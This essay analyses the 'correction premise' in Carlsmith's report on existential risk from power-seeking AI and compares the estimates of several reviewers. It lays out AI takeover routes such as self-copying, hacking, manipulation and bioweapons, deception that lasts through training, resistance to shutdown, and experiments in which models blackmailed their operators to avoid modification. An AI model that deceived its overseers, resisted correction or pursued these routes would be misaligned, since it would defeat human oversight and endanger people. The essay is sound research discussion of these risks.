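Aschenbrenner thought that societies are far too cautious about new technology and would take extraordinary steps to shut down AI systems that went wrong. He mentioned nuclear energy, biotechnology and local opposition to new buildings, but his main examples came from the Covid-19 pandemic. American regulators paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine over what he called "astronomically small side effects" while a dangerous variant was spreading. In 2020, no country ran human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately expose vaccinated volunteers to a virus. He thought such trials could have made vaccines available at least six months earlier.

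Aschenbrenner's most interesting argument was that competition may not make governments reckless with AI, since it did not make them reckless with vaccines. A country that had vaccinated its people six months before its rivals would have gained a huge advantage, yet governments were still too cautious to try. Carlsmith agreed that human caution was helpful to keep in mind, but he cited gain-of-function research, in which scientists sometimes make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, as an example of a lack of caution.

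In the vaccine examples, caution delayed the remedy while the disaster continued. Correcting an AI disaster might also take drastic remedies, such as switching off systems that hospitals and banks depend on, and cautious governments might hesitate over those too. The examples therefore support Aschenbrenner's view only if governments see leaving the AI running as the bigger risk.

Caution also has to be nearly universal to prevent an AI takeover. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before large-scale trials were complete. Approving a vaccine too early mostly endangers the people who take it, but a misaligned AI system released in one country can act in others. The correction premise also assumes that deployed AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage. If people were as cautious as Aschenbrenner believed, that damage would be less likely, yet he accepted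 Carlsmith's 65% estimate for it.

The pause of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine shows that regulators can stop a product quickly, on limited evidence, when they have authority over it and the manufacturer cooperates. Similar authority over AI companies would be useful early in a disaster, but less useful against a system that had already copied itself elsewhere.

Carlsmith often used climate change to illustrate how people can fail to deal with a known danger. Aschenbrenner replied that people respond more strongly to greater threats: "When the Nazis threatened to take over the world, we got our act together". But Carlsmith expected that in most of the futures where humanity loses power, people would want very much to stop it and be unable to. The Second World War is good evidence that people will make an enormous effort against a threat they recognise, but the Allies were fighting other humans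 and had more people and factories than their enemies.

### Sudden progress and long deception

Aschenbrenner thought these checks might fail in two situations. One was a sudden leap in AI capability, often called "foom". If someone in a garage could suddenly build an advanced APS system in a world like today's, he wrote, "we are doomed". The other was deception that many AI systems kept up for years. He wanted more research on how likely each was, and said the results could substantially change his estimate.

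Carlsmith called the garage scenario a straw man. He thought a single system or group could plausibly take over without such an extreme leap. A realistic lead in science, strategy and AI research might be enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to take control of the world against all opposition. He admitted that anyone making this argument has to explain why no country or company has done it already. He suggested that advanced AI would make technology more powerful and technological change faster and less even, and that power has tended to become more centralised over history.

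For the second situation, Aschenbrenner imagined an AI system that behaves well in every test and in ordinary use. Competition leads everyone, including the armed forces, to adopt it. Ten years later, it reveals its real aims and takes over. He found this hard to believe because the same or very similar systems would have to control every large military in the world. Any sufficiently strong force outside their control could stop them. He doubted that China, for example, would put American AI systems in charge of its army.

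Carlsmith did not expect one system to fool the whole world for years either, though he did expect deception to be common, because a system that wants power later has an obvious reason to behave well now. But he thought AI systems would take much of their power instead of waiting for people to hand it over. For example, a system might copy itself onto the internet and quietly make money, and people might never get rid of it and just live with the problem. He thought Aschenbrenner assumed people would correct every seizure of power short of a world takeover.

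He was also unsure how much deception a takeover would need. In one of his thought experiments, people breed superintelligent chimpanzees that do extremely useful work in return for food and entertainment. Some of the chimpanzees might deceive their employers, but others could gain a lot of power openly, because people would still find it profitable to employ them. This is a good answer to Aschenbrenner's objection that nobody could keep a secret for so long, but it is less clear why people would keep employing the chimpanzees after a trillion-dollar disaster.

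Aschenbrenner later expected something much closer to the first of his two exceptions. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024, he argued that AI could plausibly do the work of AI researchers by 2027, and that large numbers of such systems might then compress a decade of progress into a year or less. He still thought people could solve the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than themselves, but warned that things could easily go wrong during such rapid progress. The essays do not give a new probability for the correction premise. But he gave his 20% when he expected APS systems to arrive late, among many other capable AIs, so it is a poor guide to his current estimate.

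### Piecemeal or sudden disempowerment

Garfinkel found Carlsmith's discussion of correction "reasonably persuasive", though he had trouble separating the premise from the one before it. He was unsure which outcomes would count, and he could not picture how humanity would lose power by accident without a dramatic disaster. He asked whether it could happen gradually, with some AI systems removing one "unit" of human agency one year and others removing another the next, or whether he should imagine a particular disaster that changes everything at once. He thought this probably affected whether people could change course in time.

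Carlsmith said he would like to be clearer about this. He thought piecemeal disempowerment was possible, but he was more optimistic that people would notice and work together to prevent it if it was slow. He told Garfinkel that he put the most weight on two other possibilities. In one, some of the AI systems gain a decisive strategic advantage and take nearly all the power. In the other, misaligned systems all over the world gain power in different ways over a fairly short period, perhaps less than five years, without any coordinated rebellion.

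This answer brings Carlsmith closer to Aschenbrenner than their exchange suggests. Carlsmith had told Aschenbrenner that his own main concern did not require a sudden leap in capability, which is still technically true, since five years is much longer than the leap Aschenbrenner had in mind. But Carlsmith was also saying that people would probably cope if they had more time. Whether five years is enough depends on whether governments can act as quickly as they did when they paused a vaccine or need to negotiate a treaty first.

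Most of Garfinkel's optimism was about alignment, and he gave only a 15% chance that aligned systems would be much harder to build. One of his reasons also matters for correction. He argued that a system that learned by trial and error would not go straight from being a helpful personal assistant to conquering the world. It would first make clumsy attempts at violence or manipulation, and the people training it would notice and discourage them. He compared it to a Bond villain who has to learn world domination the way other people learn to ride a bicycle, and is told to stop long before he gets good at it.

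Garfinkel acknowledged that this argument is weaker for systems that plan, because such a system could try out its bad ideas in an internal simulation that nobody else can understand. Carlsmith had a similar worry that training might reward good behaviour from a system that was only waiting for a better opportunity. People would then never see the clumsy early attempts, so they would need to find out how the system was reasoning as well as watch what it did.

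Garfinkel also suggested that dangerous behaviour might come from the way many AI systems interact, even if none seeks power by itself. An automated company, for instance, might consist of thousands of separate models. He was generally more optimistic about this case because keeping humans involved in certain decisions looked much more promising as a safeguard. Carlsmith agreed, but noted that people might have to understand both a complicated institution and the opaque models inside it. People could correct the problem by changing how the models work together, without outwitting a single system that is trying to stop them.

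### Thorstad and Anonymous 2

According to the published summary of his review, Thorstad was sceptical of permanent disempowerment and wanted a clearer account of planning and strategic awareness, as well as a more positive argument that AI systems would seek power. The summary does not explain why he chose 0.5%. Permanence is a demanding condition, since a takeover that humans reversed after fifty years would not count. But a figure this low still requires near-certainty that humans would keep or regain power after misaligned AI had done enormous damage.

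Thorstad has since written about power-seeking at greater length, first in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), a Global Priorities Institute working paper, and then in a newer version, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026). In the newer version, he criticizes the arguments that AI systems will seek dangerous amounts of power. He mentions that one could also question whether the worst kinds of disempowerment would happen, but says he takes a different approach.

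Thorstad's main argument separates three claims: that power would help an AI system achieve many possible goals, that the system will pursue power, and that it will pursue so much that getting it would permanently disempower humanity. The first claim does not imply the second. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his own goals, he says, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The second claim does not imply the third either, because a system might want only limited power. He argues that Carlsmith needs the third claim, which is much stronger, and that nobody has given a good enough argument for it.

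Thorstad thinks the usual examples of misaligned AI are too minor to show this. In one, an AI agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. He expects more advanced systems to understand people's intentions better. As an informal test, he told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence about what such a system would do, since, as Thorstad notes, a system planning to disempower humanity would be unlikely to say so.

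Thorstad also examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In their model, an agent might have to choose between shutting down, which leaves it no further options, and entering a room where it has several. Across all possible ways of reassigning the rewards among the outcomes, entering the room is better at least as often as shutting down. Turner and colleagues concluded that many AI agents would resist being switched off. Thorstad points out that this matters mainly for the correction premise, because it answers the objection that people could easily shut down a system that was trying to disempower them. It does not show that the system would want to disempower them.

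Thorstad also objects to the theorem's reliance on counting options. Suppose that designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same counting argument, most agents would now tend to choose Dreamland, so designers could solve the problem by telling AI systems about it. If an intelligent system would see through this trick, as Thorstad suspects, then counting options is a bad way to predict whether it would resist shutdown. This is a good objection to the theorem, but it is not evidence that a real system would let people switch it off, because a system may resist in order to achieve a particular goal, however many options it has.

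This does little to support Thorstad's 0.5%. The correction premise assumes that some AI systems have already sought power and caused a trillion dollars of damage, so general doubts about whether they would seek power don't apply. His distinction between some power and total power is more relevant, because systems that did that much damage might still seek only limited power. But Carlsmith's premise is about the combined power that all the systems gain. If thousands of systems each seek a moderate amount, there may be little left for humans.

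Anonymous 2 was even more confident that correction would succeed. According to the published summary of their review, they thought Carlsmith had neglected the links between misaligned AI and human misuse of AI. Misuse might provide both warning shots and corrective feedback, meaning that people learn from harm and change what they do. For example, criminals might use AI to attack banks and hospitals, and better defences against them could later help against misaligned AI. Victims usually notice harms such as theft, so people could learn from misuse even if deceptive AI systems stayed hidden for years instead of revealing themselves while they were still weak.

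Those lessons may not transfer well, because the police would be looking for a human criminal, not a system that deceives its own operators. Widespread misuse could also weaken governments before they had to deal with misaligned AI. Another difficulty is that Anonymous 2 gave the trillion-dollar disaster more than an 80% chance. They must therefore have expected that the lessons of misuse would probably not prevent it, but that people would almost certainly stop it from growing into a takeover.

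That is possible, since a disaster on that scale could get much more attention than ordinary crime. But the number may also come from a misunderstanding. Anonymous 2 gave far less than a 0.1% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, and according to the published summary, they may have misread that premise. If they took it as a question about the overall chance of catastrophe, they may have made the same mistake with the correction premise.

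## Carlsmith and the reviewers near even odds

Carlsmith challenged nearly every reason Aschenbrenner gave for optimism, but he still puts the chance of successful correction at 60%. He explains the figure in only a few sentences. A trillion dollars of damage is very far from the disempowerment of everyone, and he doesn't think one must lead to the other, especially in a slow take-off. But he also thinks a world where misaligned AI has already done this much harm is in serious trouble and might not recover. Most of his reasoning is in an earlier part of the draft, about what people might do once deployed systems start seeking power.

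### Reasons to expect a recovery

Carlsmith expected people to respond to a serious incident in ways that would make the next one less likely. Companies might recall products, governments might pass laws or sign treaties, and developers might change their safety practices. A frightening enough failure could even lead to previously unthinkable worldwide bans on some kinds of automated system. He found it plausible that AI systems would steal money, seize infrastructure and manipulate people on a large scale, in increasingly severe failures, and that humans would still contain them.

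He also gave some historical examples of restraint. Nuclear accidents helped persuade the United States and other countries to use much less nuclear power, perhaps to their detriment. He thinks that in 1950 he would have predicted wider spread and more use of nuclear weapons than had occurred by 2021. People have also held back from cloning humans, mainly for ethical reasons.

These examples show that people sometimes give up a technology that looks profitable or powerful. But a reactor stays off after its operators shut it down, and a country does not fall behind its rivals by forgoing human cloning. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison because they bring power, and restraint has been only partial, since most of the countries that built them have kept them.

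All of these responses take time, which is why the speed of take-off matters so much to Carlsmith's estimate. Rapid progress would leave less time to learn from failures, disrupt society in other ways, and make a short lead more valuable, whether the lead belongs to a misaligned system or to people trying to stop one. If the capability of the best AI systems doubles every year, on some measure, a group three months ahead of its rivals has an advantage of about 19%. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes the group's systems eight times as capable as its rivals'.

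### What a lasting correction would have to change

Shutting down the systems that caused a disaster would not stop people from building more like them. Carlsmith thought an adequate response would probably have to change at least one of the conditions behind the failure: the strong incentives to use APS systems, the difficulty of aligning them, and the number of people and organisations able to take the risk. The first two are premises 2 and 3 of his argument, so anyone estimating the correction premise has to assume both were true before the disaster.

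Changing one of the three conditions might be enough, though. If researchers found a cheap and reliable way to align APS systems, the number of companies wanting to build them would matter much less. If only two governments could build them, those governments might agree to stop even while alignment remained unsolved. Carlsmith thought corrective measures could well be enough to avert catastrophe, but said it would be unsurprising if these conditions proved hard to change.

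Attempts to correct a misaligned system can hide the problem instead of fixing it. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect, and the training may even teach it which lies those are. More capable systems are also better at predicting which attempts to gain power people would notice. Visible failures could therefore become less common without any improvement in alignment, and people might conclude that earlier systems misbehaved because they were less intelligent. Carlsmith adds that the period of open misbehaviour could be very short, because a system that understands why power is useful may soon understand how to avoid getting caught.

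This weakens the hope that people will learn from small accidents, but the correction premise assumes a trillion dollars of damage, which would be hard to overlook. By then, at least some systems would have failed to hide what they were doing, or stopped trying to. The more relevant danger is that people would fix the systems they had caught and trust the others too much.

Another difficulty is that an aligned system may be more expensive or less capable than a risky one, a disadvantage researchers call an "alignment tax". Without strong coordination, careful developers who accept this disadvantage fall behind careless ones. Carlsmith notes that people who use aligned AI to fight misaligned AI would have the same problem, since their tools would be weaker.

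He also thought that most of the world's careful people might know that certain systems were dangerous and still be unable to stop others from using them. He compared this to climate change. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments were discussing it at the highest levels by the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse when Carlsmith wrote. He acknowledged that harm from AI may be more immediate and easier to trace to its cause. That difference is large, because a trillion-dollar AI disaster would give people more reason to act immediately than a slow rise in temperature does.

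Carlsmith argues that a misaligned system with long-term goals may behave well for years after people start using it, because an open attempt to gain power is too risky. If other AI systems then throw society into chaos, the risk of getting caught may fall enough to make an attempt worthwhile. A disaster could therefore alert people to the danger but also prompt systems that nobody had suspected to seek power. This would make a takeover more likely after a trillion dollars of damage, even if the systems that did the damage were too weak to take over themselves.

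### How AI systems could gain power

Carlsmith lists eleven factors that could decide whether a power-seeking AI system gains power, partly to make the danger concrete and partly to show how much could get in the way. A system might make itself more capable, for instance, but that could require computing power, data and slow experiments in the real world. It might hack into other computers, but its success would depend on how good the defences are by then. It could use stolen or earned money to rent computers, but the factories that make advanced chips cost billions of dollars and are difficult to build in secret. The list also includes secrecy, since people can resist more easily once they know what is happening.

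A system could also get people to work for it by paying, persuading or threatening them. It might influence elections, lobby governments or spread mistrust among those who would otherwise organise against it. Automated factories, vehicles and weapons, which may be much more common by the time APS systems exist, would reduce its need for human helpers. New technology could help too, though developing it often requires laboratories and staff. Copies of one system might coordinate better than any group of humans. Finally, a system could cause or threaten destruction with biological weapons, drones or attacks on food and water supplies.

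In a war, an AI system might have no "return address" for humans to threaten with retaliation, and a biological weapon would not harm it directly. Humans would also have advantages, since they built most of the world's infrastructure for their own use. Carlsmith warns against assuming that a system better than humans at something can do anything. A system that outperforms the best individual scientist may still be less capable than a large, well-equipped research institute.

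The list reasonably supports an estimate well below 100%, because many of the routes depend on physical things that take time to build or acquire. But a system would not need all the routes, so the list does not support a very low estimate. Carlsmith points out that a system might gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling useful services, which would leave people with no obvious crime to respond to.

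A system that had gained some power would also have a reason to prevent later correction. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) mentions that a superintelligent agent's best way to pursue power might include killing or enslaving humans so that they could never threaten it. This would make the disempowerment permanent, as the correction premise requires. But an APS system need not be superintelligent, and a weaker system that openly attacked humanity might quickly be destroyed.

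### How Carlsmith's view changed

Carlsmith was not very confident in his original numbers. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the overall risk ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. The argument described a very specific future, and he suspected that predictions of this kind are usually wrong. The people he discussed the subject with most, many of them friends and colleagues, were also unusually worried about it. He tried to allow for both problems in his estimates but admitted that this was difficult.

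His appendix contains a rough check on the 40%. In the six-premise argument, his figures for the last three premises multiply to about 25%. In the three-premise version, he gave 20% to a single premise that covers the same steps. If he had kept his figures for premises 4 and 6, that 20% would imply about a 32% chance of failure to correct. But the two versions are not quite comparable, because the shorter one does not assume strong incentives to build APS systems. Weaker incentives would probably mean fewer dangerous systems in use and less chance of a disaster in the first place, so some of the difference comes from premise 4.

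In a reply to Soares, Carlsmith said he was considering revising the correction premise to reflect a closer link between trillion-dollar disasters and full disempowerment. A closer link need not mean a higher overall risk. His original figures give a 26% chance, if the first three premises are true, that a disaster happens and then grows into permanent disempowerment (65% × 40%). Someone who thought that AI systems able to do a trillion dollars of damage could usually take over as well might give 40% to the disaster and 65% to the failure of correction, which also comes to 26%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate but gave no new figures for the separate premises, so the increase doesn't show whether he changed his estimate for the correction premise.

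Carlsmith later cut the draft to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. In March 2023, he quoted the new conclusion in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith, 2023). The conclusion again puts the overall risk above 10% and calls it "plausible" that efforts to contain and correct the problem will fail, but gives no probability for this. "Plausible" could mean 40% or 70%, so it doesn't show whether he had become more pessimistic about correction or about some earlier step.

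### Levinstein and Tarsney

Levinstein and Tarsney both put the correction premise at 50%, and Nanda put it at 64%. The next table combines each person's answers on premises 4 and 5 into probabilities for three outcomes, assuming the first three premises are true.

| | No trillion-dollar disaster | Disaster, but no permanent disempowerment | Disaster, then permanent disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
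| Carlsmith | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Levinstein | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Tarsney | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Nanda | 37% | 23% | 40% |

Levinstein and Tarsney gave the same probability that humanity would fail to correct power-seeking AI, but Levinstein's figures imply twice Tarsney's probability of permanent disempowerment because he thought a disaster was twice as likely. Carlsmith thought the most likely of the three outcomes was a disaster in which humanity kept or regained at least some of its power.

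According to the published summary of his review, Levinstein wanted Carlsmith to pay more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AI systems. The correction premise depends heavily on this balance but doesn't specify how many aligned systems exist, and premise 3 is only that they are much harder to build than misaligned ones. People would have a strong defence if a few careful companies had built aligned systems that controlled most of the world's computing power, but aligned systems may not help much if they are rare or much weaker. Carlsmith did expect defenders to have some AI on their side, including specialised tools and systems that behave well in limited settings, but he did not estimate the balance between the two sides. A reviewer who cannot estimate it has a good reason to stay near 50%.

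The summary also mentions power that humans give to AI systems voluntarily. For example, a government might let AI run its tax office, then its courts and then its army, because each change saves money. This would make correction harder, because there would be no seizure of power to notice and the government might soon be unable to work without the systems it wanted to remove. But if people understood what power they were giving up and chose to give it up, the result would fall outside Carlsmith's definition of disempowerment, so the possibility of voluntary transfers could raise or lower an estimate.

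Third, Levinstein asked for more on the advantages humans might have besides intelligence. Carlsmith grants part of this point in a footnote, saying that a lone, uneducated human would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Humans dominate chimpanzees partly because they inherit tools, knowledge and institutions from earlier generations. In a conflict with a new AI system, humans would start with nearly all of these, as well as legal authority and physical control of most buildings and machines. But an AI system can learn from what humans have written, so humans' advantage in knowledge may be much smaller than their advantage in physical control.

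Levinstein also observed that humans are not especially power-seeking. Like Thorstad's doubts about whether AI systems would seek power, this counts mainly against earlier premises.

Tarsney's main objections, as given in the published summary, do not explain his 50% estimate. He was somewhat more optimistic than Carlsmith about avoiding high-impact failures, which fits his 40% for premise 4. He also found it plausible that in some futures where AI systems disempower humanity, humans should have given those systems power but failed to. That objection concerns whether the outcome would be bad, and Tarsney gave an 80% chance that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, compared with Carlsmith's 95%.

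Carlsmith agreed with some of this, despite his 95% estimate. He thought that sophisticated AI systems might deserve moral concern and might eventually have just claims to political rights. He also thought that sharing power with them could be right, but that humans should choose to do so deliberately and with a good understanding of what they were doing. In Tarsney's case, humans had the chance to make that choice and wrongly refused. A slave revolt is roughly comparable, since the owners lose power against their will but few people would now call that a catastrophe.

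The moral question could also affect whether correction succeeds. Carlsmith notes that a system seeking deployment has an incentive to appeal to people's ethical concerns about its treatment, whether or not those concerns are justified. After a disaster, the same appeal could make people hesitate to switch off systems that had not yet done anything wrong. Some of that hesitation might be right, which would make it harder to overcome.

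### Nanda and the role of warning shots

Nanda thought the argument should treat warning shots as a separate variable. Carlsmith's draft splits their effect between two premises. He gives them as one reason to doubt premise 4 and discusses them again as a way for people to learn to correct the problem. A LessWrong commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* had a related complaint. In the commenter's summary, the systems probably won't try to deceive people, but if they do, people will probably notice, and in any case warning shots will probably make people too afraid to deploy the systems.

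Each of these reassurances may be sensible on its own, but they are related, so the failure of one is evidence against the next.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance of clear and early warning shots. With them, the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster is 40%, and without them it is 80%. The overall chance of a disaster is then:

(0.5 × 0.4) + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2 + 0.4 = 60%

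Two-thirds of the disasters happen in worlds without good warnings (0.4 ÷ 0.6), although such worlds were only half of the total at the start. Now suppose that, after a disaster, correction fails 40% of the time if there were good warnings and 70% of the time if there were not. The probability of the correction premise is:

(⅓ × 0.4) + (⅔ × 0.7) = 60%

Someone who kept the original 50% chance of good warnings, without adjusting for the disaster, would get 55%. The error is small here but grows if warnings have a larger effect. If good warnings cut the chance of a disaster to 10% instead of 40%, about 89% of disasters would happen without them, and the correct answer would rise to 67%. More effective warnings would therefore make disasters rarer but raise the probability of the correction premise.

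Nanda's answers of 63% on premise 4 and 64% on premise 5 are unusually precise, which could mean that he combined separate cases in this way. But the published summary doesn't include a calculation, and many sets of assumptions would produce the same two numbers.

Dividing worlds into those with and without warnings also leaves out when the warnings come. Carlsmith preferred early warning shots because weaker systems are easier to control and researchers have longer to study what went wrong. A warning six months before the disaster could be early enough for responses that need only a few days, such as recalling a product, but too late to develop a new alignment method, which might take years.

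Nanda also criticised Carlsmith's discussion of deployment for relying too much on people weighing costs and benefits rationally, and too little on their biases. Carlsmith had argued, for example, that companies and governments would have strong incentives to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. Incentives only help if people recognise the risk, and a company that has spent years telling itself its product is safe may be slow to do so. Many of the same people would still be in charge after a disaster, and they would have to admit they had been wrong before they could begin to correct it.

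## Reviewers who expected correction to fail

Nanda worried that the people in charge would be slow to admit they had been wrong. Soares, who gave the correction premise 95%, thought they would rarely live long enough to have the chance. Kokotajlo also gave it 95%, and Lifland gave it 80%. Anonymous 1 (90%) and Wallace (75%) also expected correction to fail, probably for different reasons, even though their overall estimates were low.

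### Disasters that stop halfway

Soares set out two arguments in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* One is about the abilities of AI systems and would hold even if governments were wise and quick. He thought that very few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. As AI improved, he expected it to pass through this range quickly or skip it, so disasters that leave humanity able to respond would be rare. He was willing to use ten trillion dollars instead, since he did not consider one trillion a huge sum these days.

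This is because Soares thinks intelligence is the main thing an AI system needs to gain a decisive strategic advantage, since everything else is already available. His main example is a system that designs nanomachines, which spread silently until they are in every human's bloodstream and then kill everyone at once. Living cells already build proteins to order, so he expects a system that understood proteins well enough to be able to make such machines. It could get money anonymously over the internet and hire people to do the laboratory work without meeting them.

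Soares also thinks that the benefits of better reasoning come in jumps. A system that gets 90% of the way to understanding how its nanomachines would work does not get machines that are 90% as effective. He said he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work from trained software engineers that he could not do with a million hours from six-year-olds. He thinks a system might cross the dangerous threshold in a weekend if AI developers are making advances as large as the step from a rat to a monkey.

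Carlsmith found the example of the six-year-olds more convincing than the one about nanomachines. He noted that flying is sharply different from not flying, but that the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and took years to improve enough to cross the Atlantic. Similarly, he suggested, a system might do some impressive things when it could almost build nanotechnology. Soares agreed, but said that a design 90% of the way there would not let anyone "90%-save the world".

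That answer is more convincing for attempts to prevent a disaster than for disasters themselves. Soares believes that people can end the danger only by using AI to stop anyone else from building a system that destroys the world, and a plan that nearly does this still fails. But a biological weapon that nearly works can kill many millions of people and leave the rest alive, which is the kind of disaster he expected to be rare.

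Carlsmith also asked for examples of dangerous abilities besides nanotechnology. He found it harder to tell a convincing story in which an AI system takes over through persuasion, economic success or the seizure of ordinary weapons, especially if it cannot hack at will. Soares thought that unlimited hacking, nanotechnology, biotechnology, direct manipulation of human minds and unknown tricks of physics were easily enough for a takeover. But the order in which these abilities arrive matters as much as their number. If large-scale fraud and sabotage become possible years before anything on Soares's list, there is plenty of time for survivable disasters to happen first.

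The narrow range would raise the probability of the correction premise almost regardless of how well people respond, because a disaster that kills everyone also counts as doing over a trillion dollars of damage. As an invented example, suppose 90 of every 100 disasters over a trillion dollars come from systems nobody could stop, and people correct two-thirds of the other ten. Correction then fails in about 93 cases out of 100. If only 20 come from unstoppable systems and people still correct two-thirds of the rest, it fails in about 47.

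Carlsmith was sympathetic to this argument and, in replying to it, mentioned revising his estimate. The exchange leaves little doubt that trillion-dollar disasters and full disempowerment are linked, but it does not establish how strongly. Carlsmith asked how Soares's estimates would change if take-off were slower or a decisive advantage were harder to get, because he suspected that much of their disagreement was about those two assumptions. Soares considered the case for such an advantage clear-cut and gave no alternative numbers.

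The argument is weaker for damage that builds up from many sources. Soares pictures a system crossing a threshold, but Carlsmith counts the combined damage. A thousand frauds that cost a billion dollars each add up to a trillion, even if every system behind them is far too weak to take over. Soares also said that he had replaced Carlsmith's APS systems with his own idea of a worrying AI system, one that can reason long and deeply enough to reach what he called "the Scary Stuff". He acknowledged that this might explain some of the disagreement. The weaker the systems that count, the more easily a costly disaster could happen without a takeover.

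### Whether society would use a warning

Soares also argued that people would waste a warning even if they were lucky enough to get one. He described Covid-19 as a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and his bet on whether society would now deal with biological risks was "lol no. Not even close." He didn't expect every country to stop gain-of-function research, or anyone to build and maintain the machinery to develop and distribute vaccines quickly.

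Soares chose gain-of-function research because it ought to be an easy case. In his view, it has very doubtful benefits and huge risks, and its only defenders are a handful of academics. AI has large, visible benefits, and enormous businesses stand to make money from it. If civilisation cannot stop gain-of-function research, he saw no reason to expect it to make AI safe. He expected institutions to carry on out of inertia and researchers to keep believing in their work. After a disaster, they could easily say that the system made its mistake only because it was too stupid, and use that as a reason to build a more capable one.

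Carlsmith found the comparison "fairly compelling" but returned to the example of nuclear power, which people turned against after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Both were much smaller disasters than Covid-19, though Chernobyl's cost was close to the trillion dollars assumed in the correction premise.

The reactions may have differed partly because everyone knew a reactor had caused the Chernobyl disaster. Scientists still disagree about whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory, so people who wanted to continue gain-of-function research could deny any connection to the pandemic. An AI disaster could be like either case. The correction premise assumes that misaligned AI caused the damage, but not that the public knows it. Covid-19 would be the better guide if a banking system collapsed and investigators spent two years arguing over whether an AI system or a careless trader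 was responsible.

Carlsmith then described an unmistakable disaster. A rogue AI system crashes the financial system and tries to kill everyone with a biological weapon. It kills 50 million people before humans regain control, perhaps by turning off the entire internet and destroying huge numbers of computers. He expected people to respond with a worldwide backlash, bans on research and threats to bomb any country that built a large enough computing cluster, not to decide that the system just needed to be smarter.

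Soares agreed that an AI system killing 50 million people might be enough to change people's minds. But he thought it would not happen, because the system would have to be able to kill that many people but not everyone, and he considered that range of capability too narrow.

Soares's answer makes the 95% depend mostly on the range of abilities being narrow. If the range is wide, disasters like Carlsmith's would be possible, and Soares has granted that people might respond to them. If it is as narrow as he thinks, his low opinion of governments hardly affects the correction premise, because governments would seldom get a chance to act. The argument about Covid-19 matters most for cases in between, such as a disaster that costs two trillion dollars, kills fairly few people and has a disputed cause. Neither Soares nor Carlsmith estimated how often people would respond well to such a disaster.

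They also disagreed about how competent people are in general. Soares expected the final years before very powerful AI to be like *Catch-22*, Joseph Heller's novel about a chaotic and absurd wartime air force, rather than the film *Saving Private Ryan*, in which soldiers carry out a clear mission. In one of his examples, an AI system is drawing up plans to kill all humans, and its developers retrain it until it seems to have stopped, despite warnings that this only hides the problem. In another, a team knows a system is unsafe but releases it because a government already has a copy and is using it even more recklessly.

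Carlsmith could easily imagine the second case. He expected a much bigger "freak-out" in the first case if the head of a leading AI company saw a plan for killing everyone, though he was less sure about subtler signs of bad intentions. He suggested that they could clarify their disagreement by predicting what people would do in such cases. Like Aschenbrenner, he thought that excessive caution could help.

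Carlsmith expected people to try AI systems in limited settings first, see what went wrong and take away some of the systems' responsibilities when necessary, rather than make a single decision to release them and hope for the best. He also expected people to work with APS systems for years before the danger was greatest, and alignment research to become gradually more useful during that time. Soares thought the dangerous final period would already have begun by the time AI could contribute significantly to AI research. He thought that whether this period lasted three months or three years mattered much less than how well people had prepared.

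### Learning from a failure

Soares returned to the subject in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They answer the title's question with "Maybe". They wrote that gain-of-function research was still going on largely unrestricted around the world in August 2025 and had become more political since the pandemic.

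The supplement includes a technical reason to expect correction to fail, which Soares barely mentioned in his review. In 1967, a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed its three astronauts during a launch rehearsal. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft. They traced the fire to a probable fault in wiring near a leaky cooling line, and worked out how the pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin had made it worse. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded.

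Soares and Yudkowsky argue that AI developers cannot investigate a failure in this way because they train their systems without knowing how they work inside. When a system misbehaves, developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare. One example is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them, which was still a problem months after well-publicised cases that ended in psychosis and suicide. Soares and Yudkowsky compare developers to alchemists who watched their colleagues go mad but did not know that mercury was the poison.

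This would make correction harder even for a government that took the disaster seriously, since it would not know what to repair. It is a weaker reason to expect a permanent takeover, because people can ban something they do not understand, just as an alchemist could have closed the laboratory without knowing which substance was poisonous.

Soares and Yudkowsky also think that people would draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. A superintelligent system would not make a clumsy attempt that people could survive, so any disaster that serves as a warning will probably come from a much weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they should hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. Anonymous 2 had hoped that such misuse would teach people to deal with misaligned AI,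 but in Soares and Yudkowsky's example it could instead help the companies that want to keep developing AI.

Their evidence for this pessimism includes cases close to the test Carlsmith had proposed. In laboratory experiments, AI systems tried to blackmail their operators, and even to kill them, to avoid being modified. Soares and Yudkowsky call the world's reaction "a collective shrug", but they admit that the systems did this only some of the time, in artificial settings, and may have been playing a role. Carlsmith was imagining a company head who finds a real plan, so the muted reaction to these experiments does not show that he was wrong.

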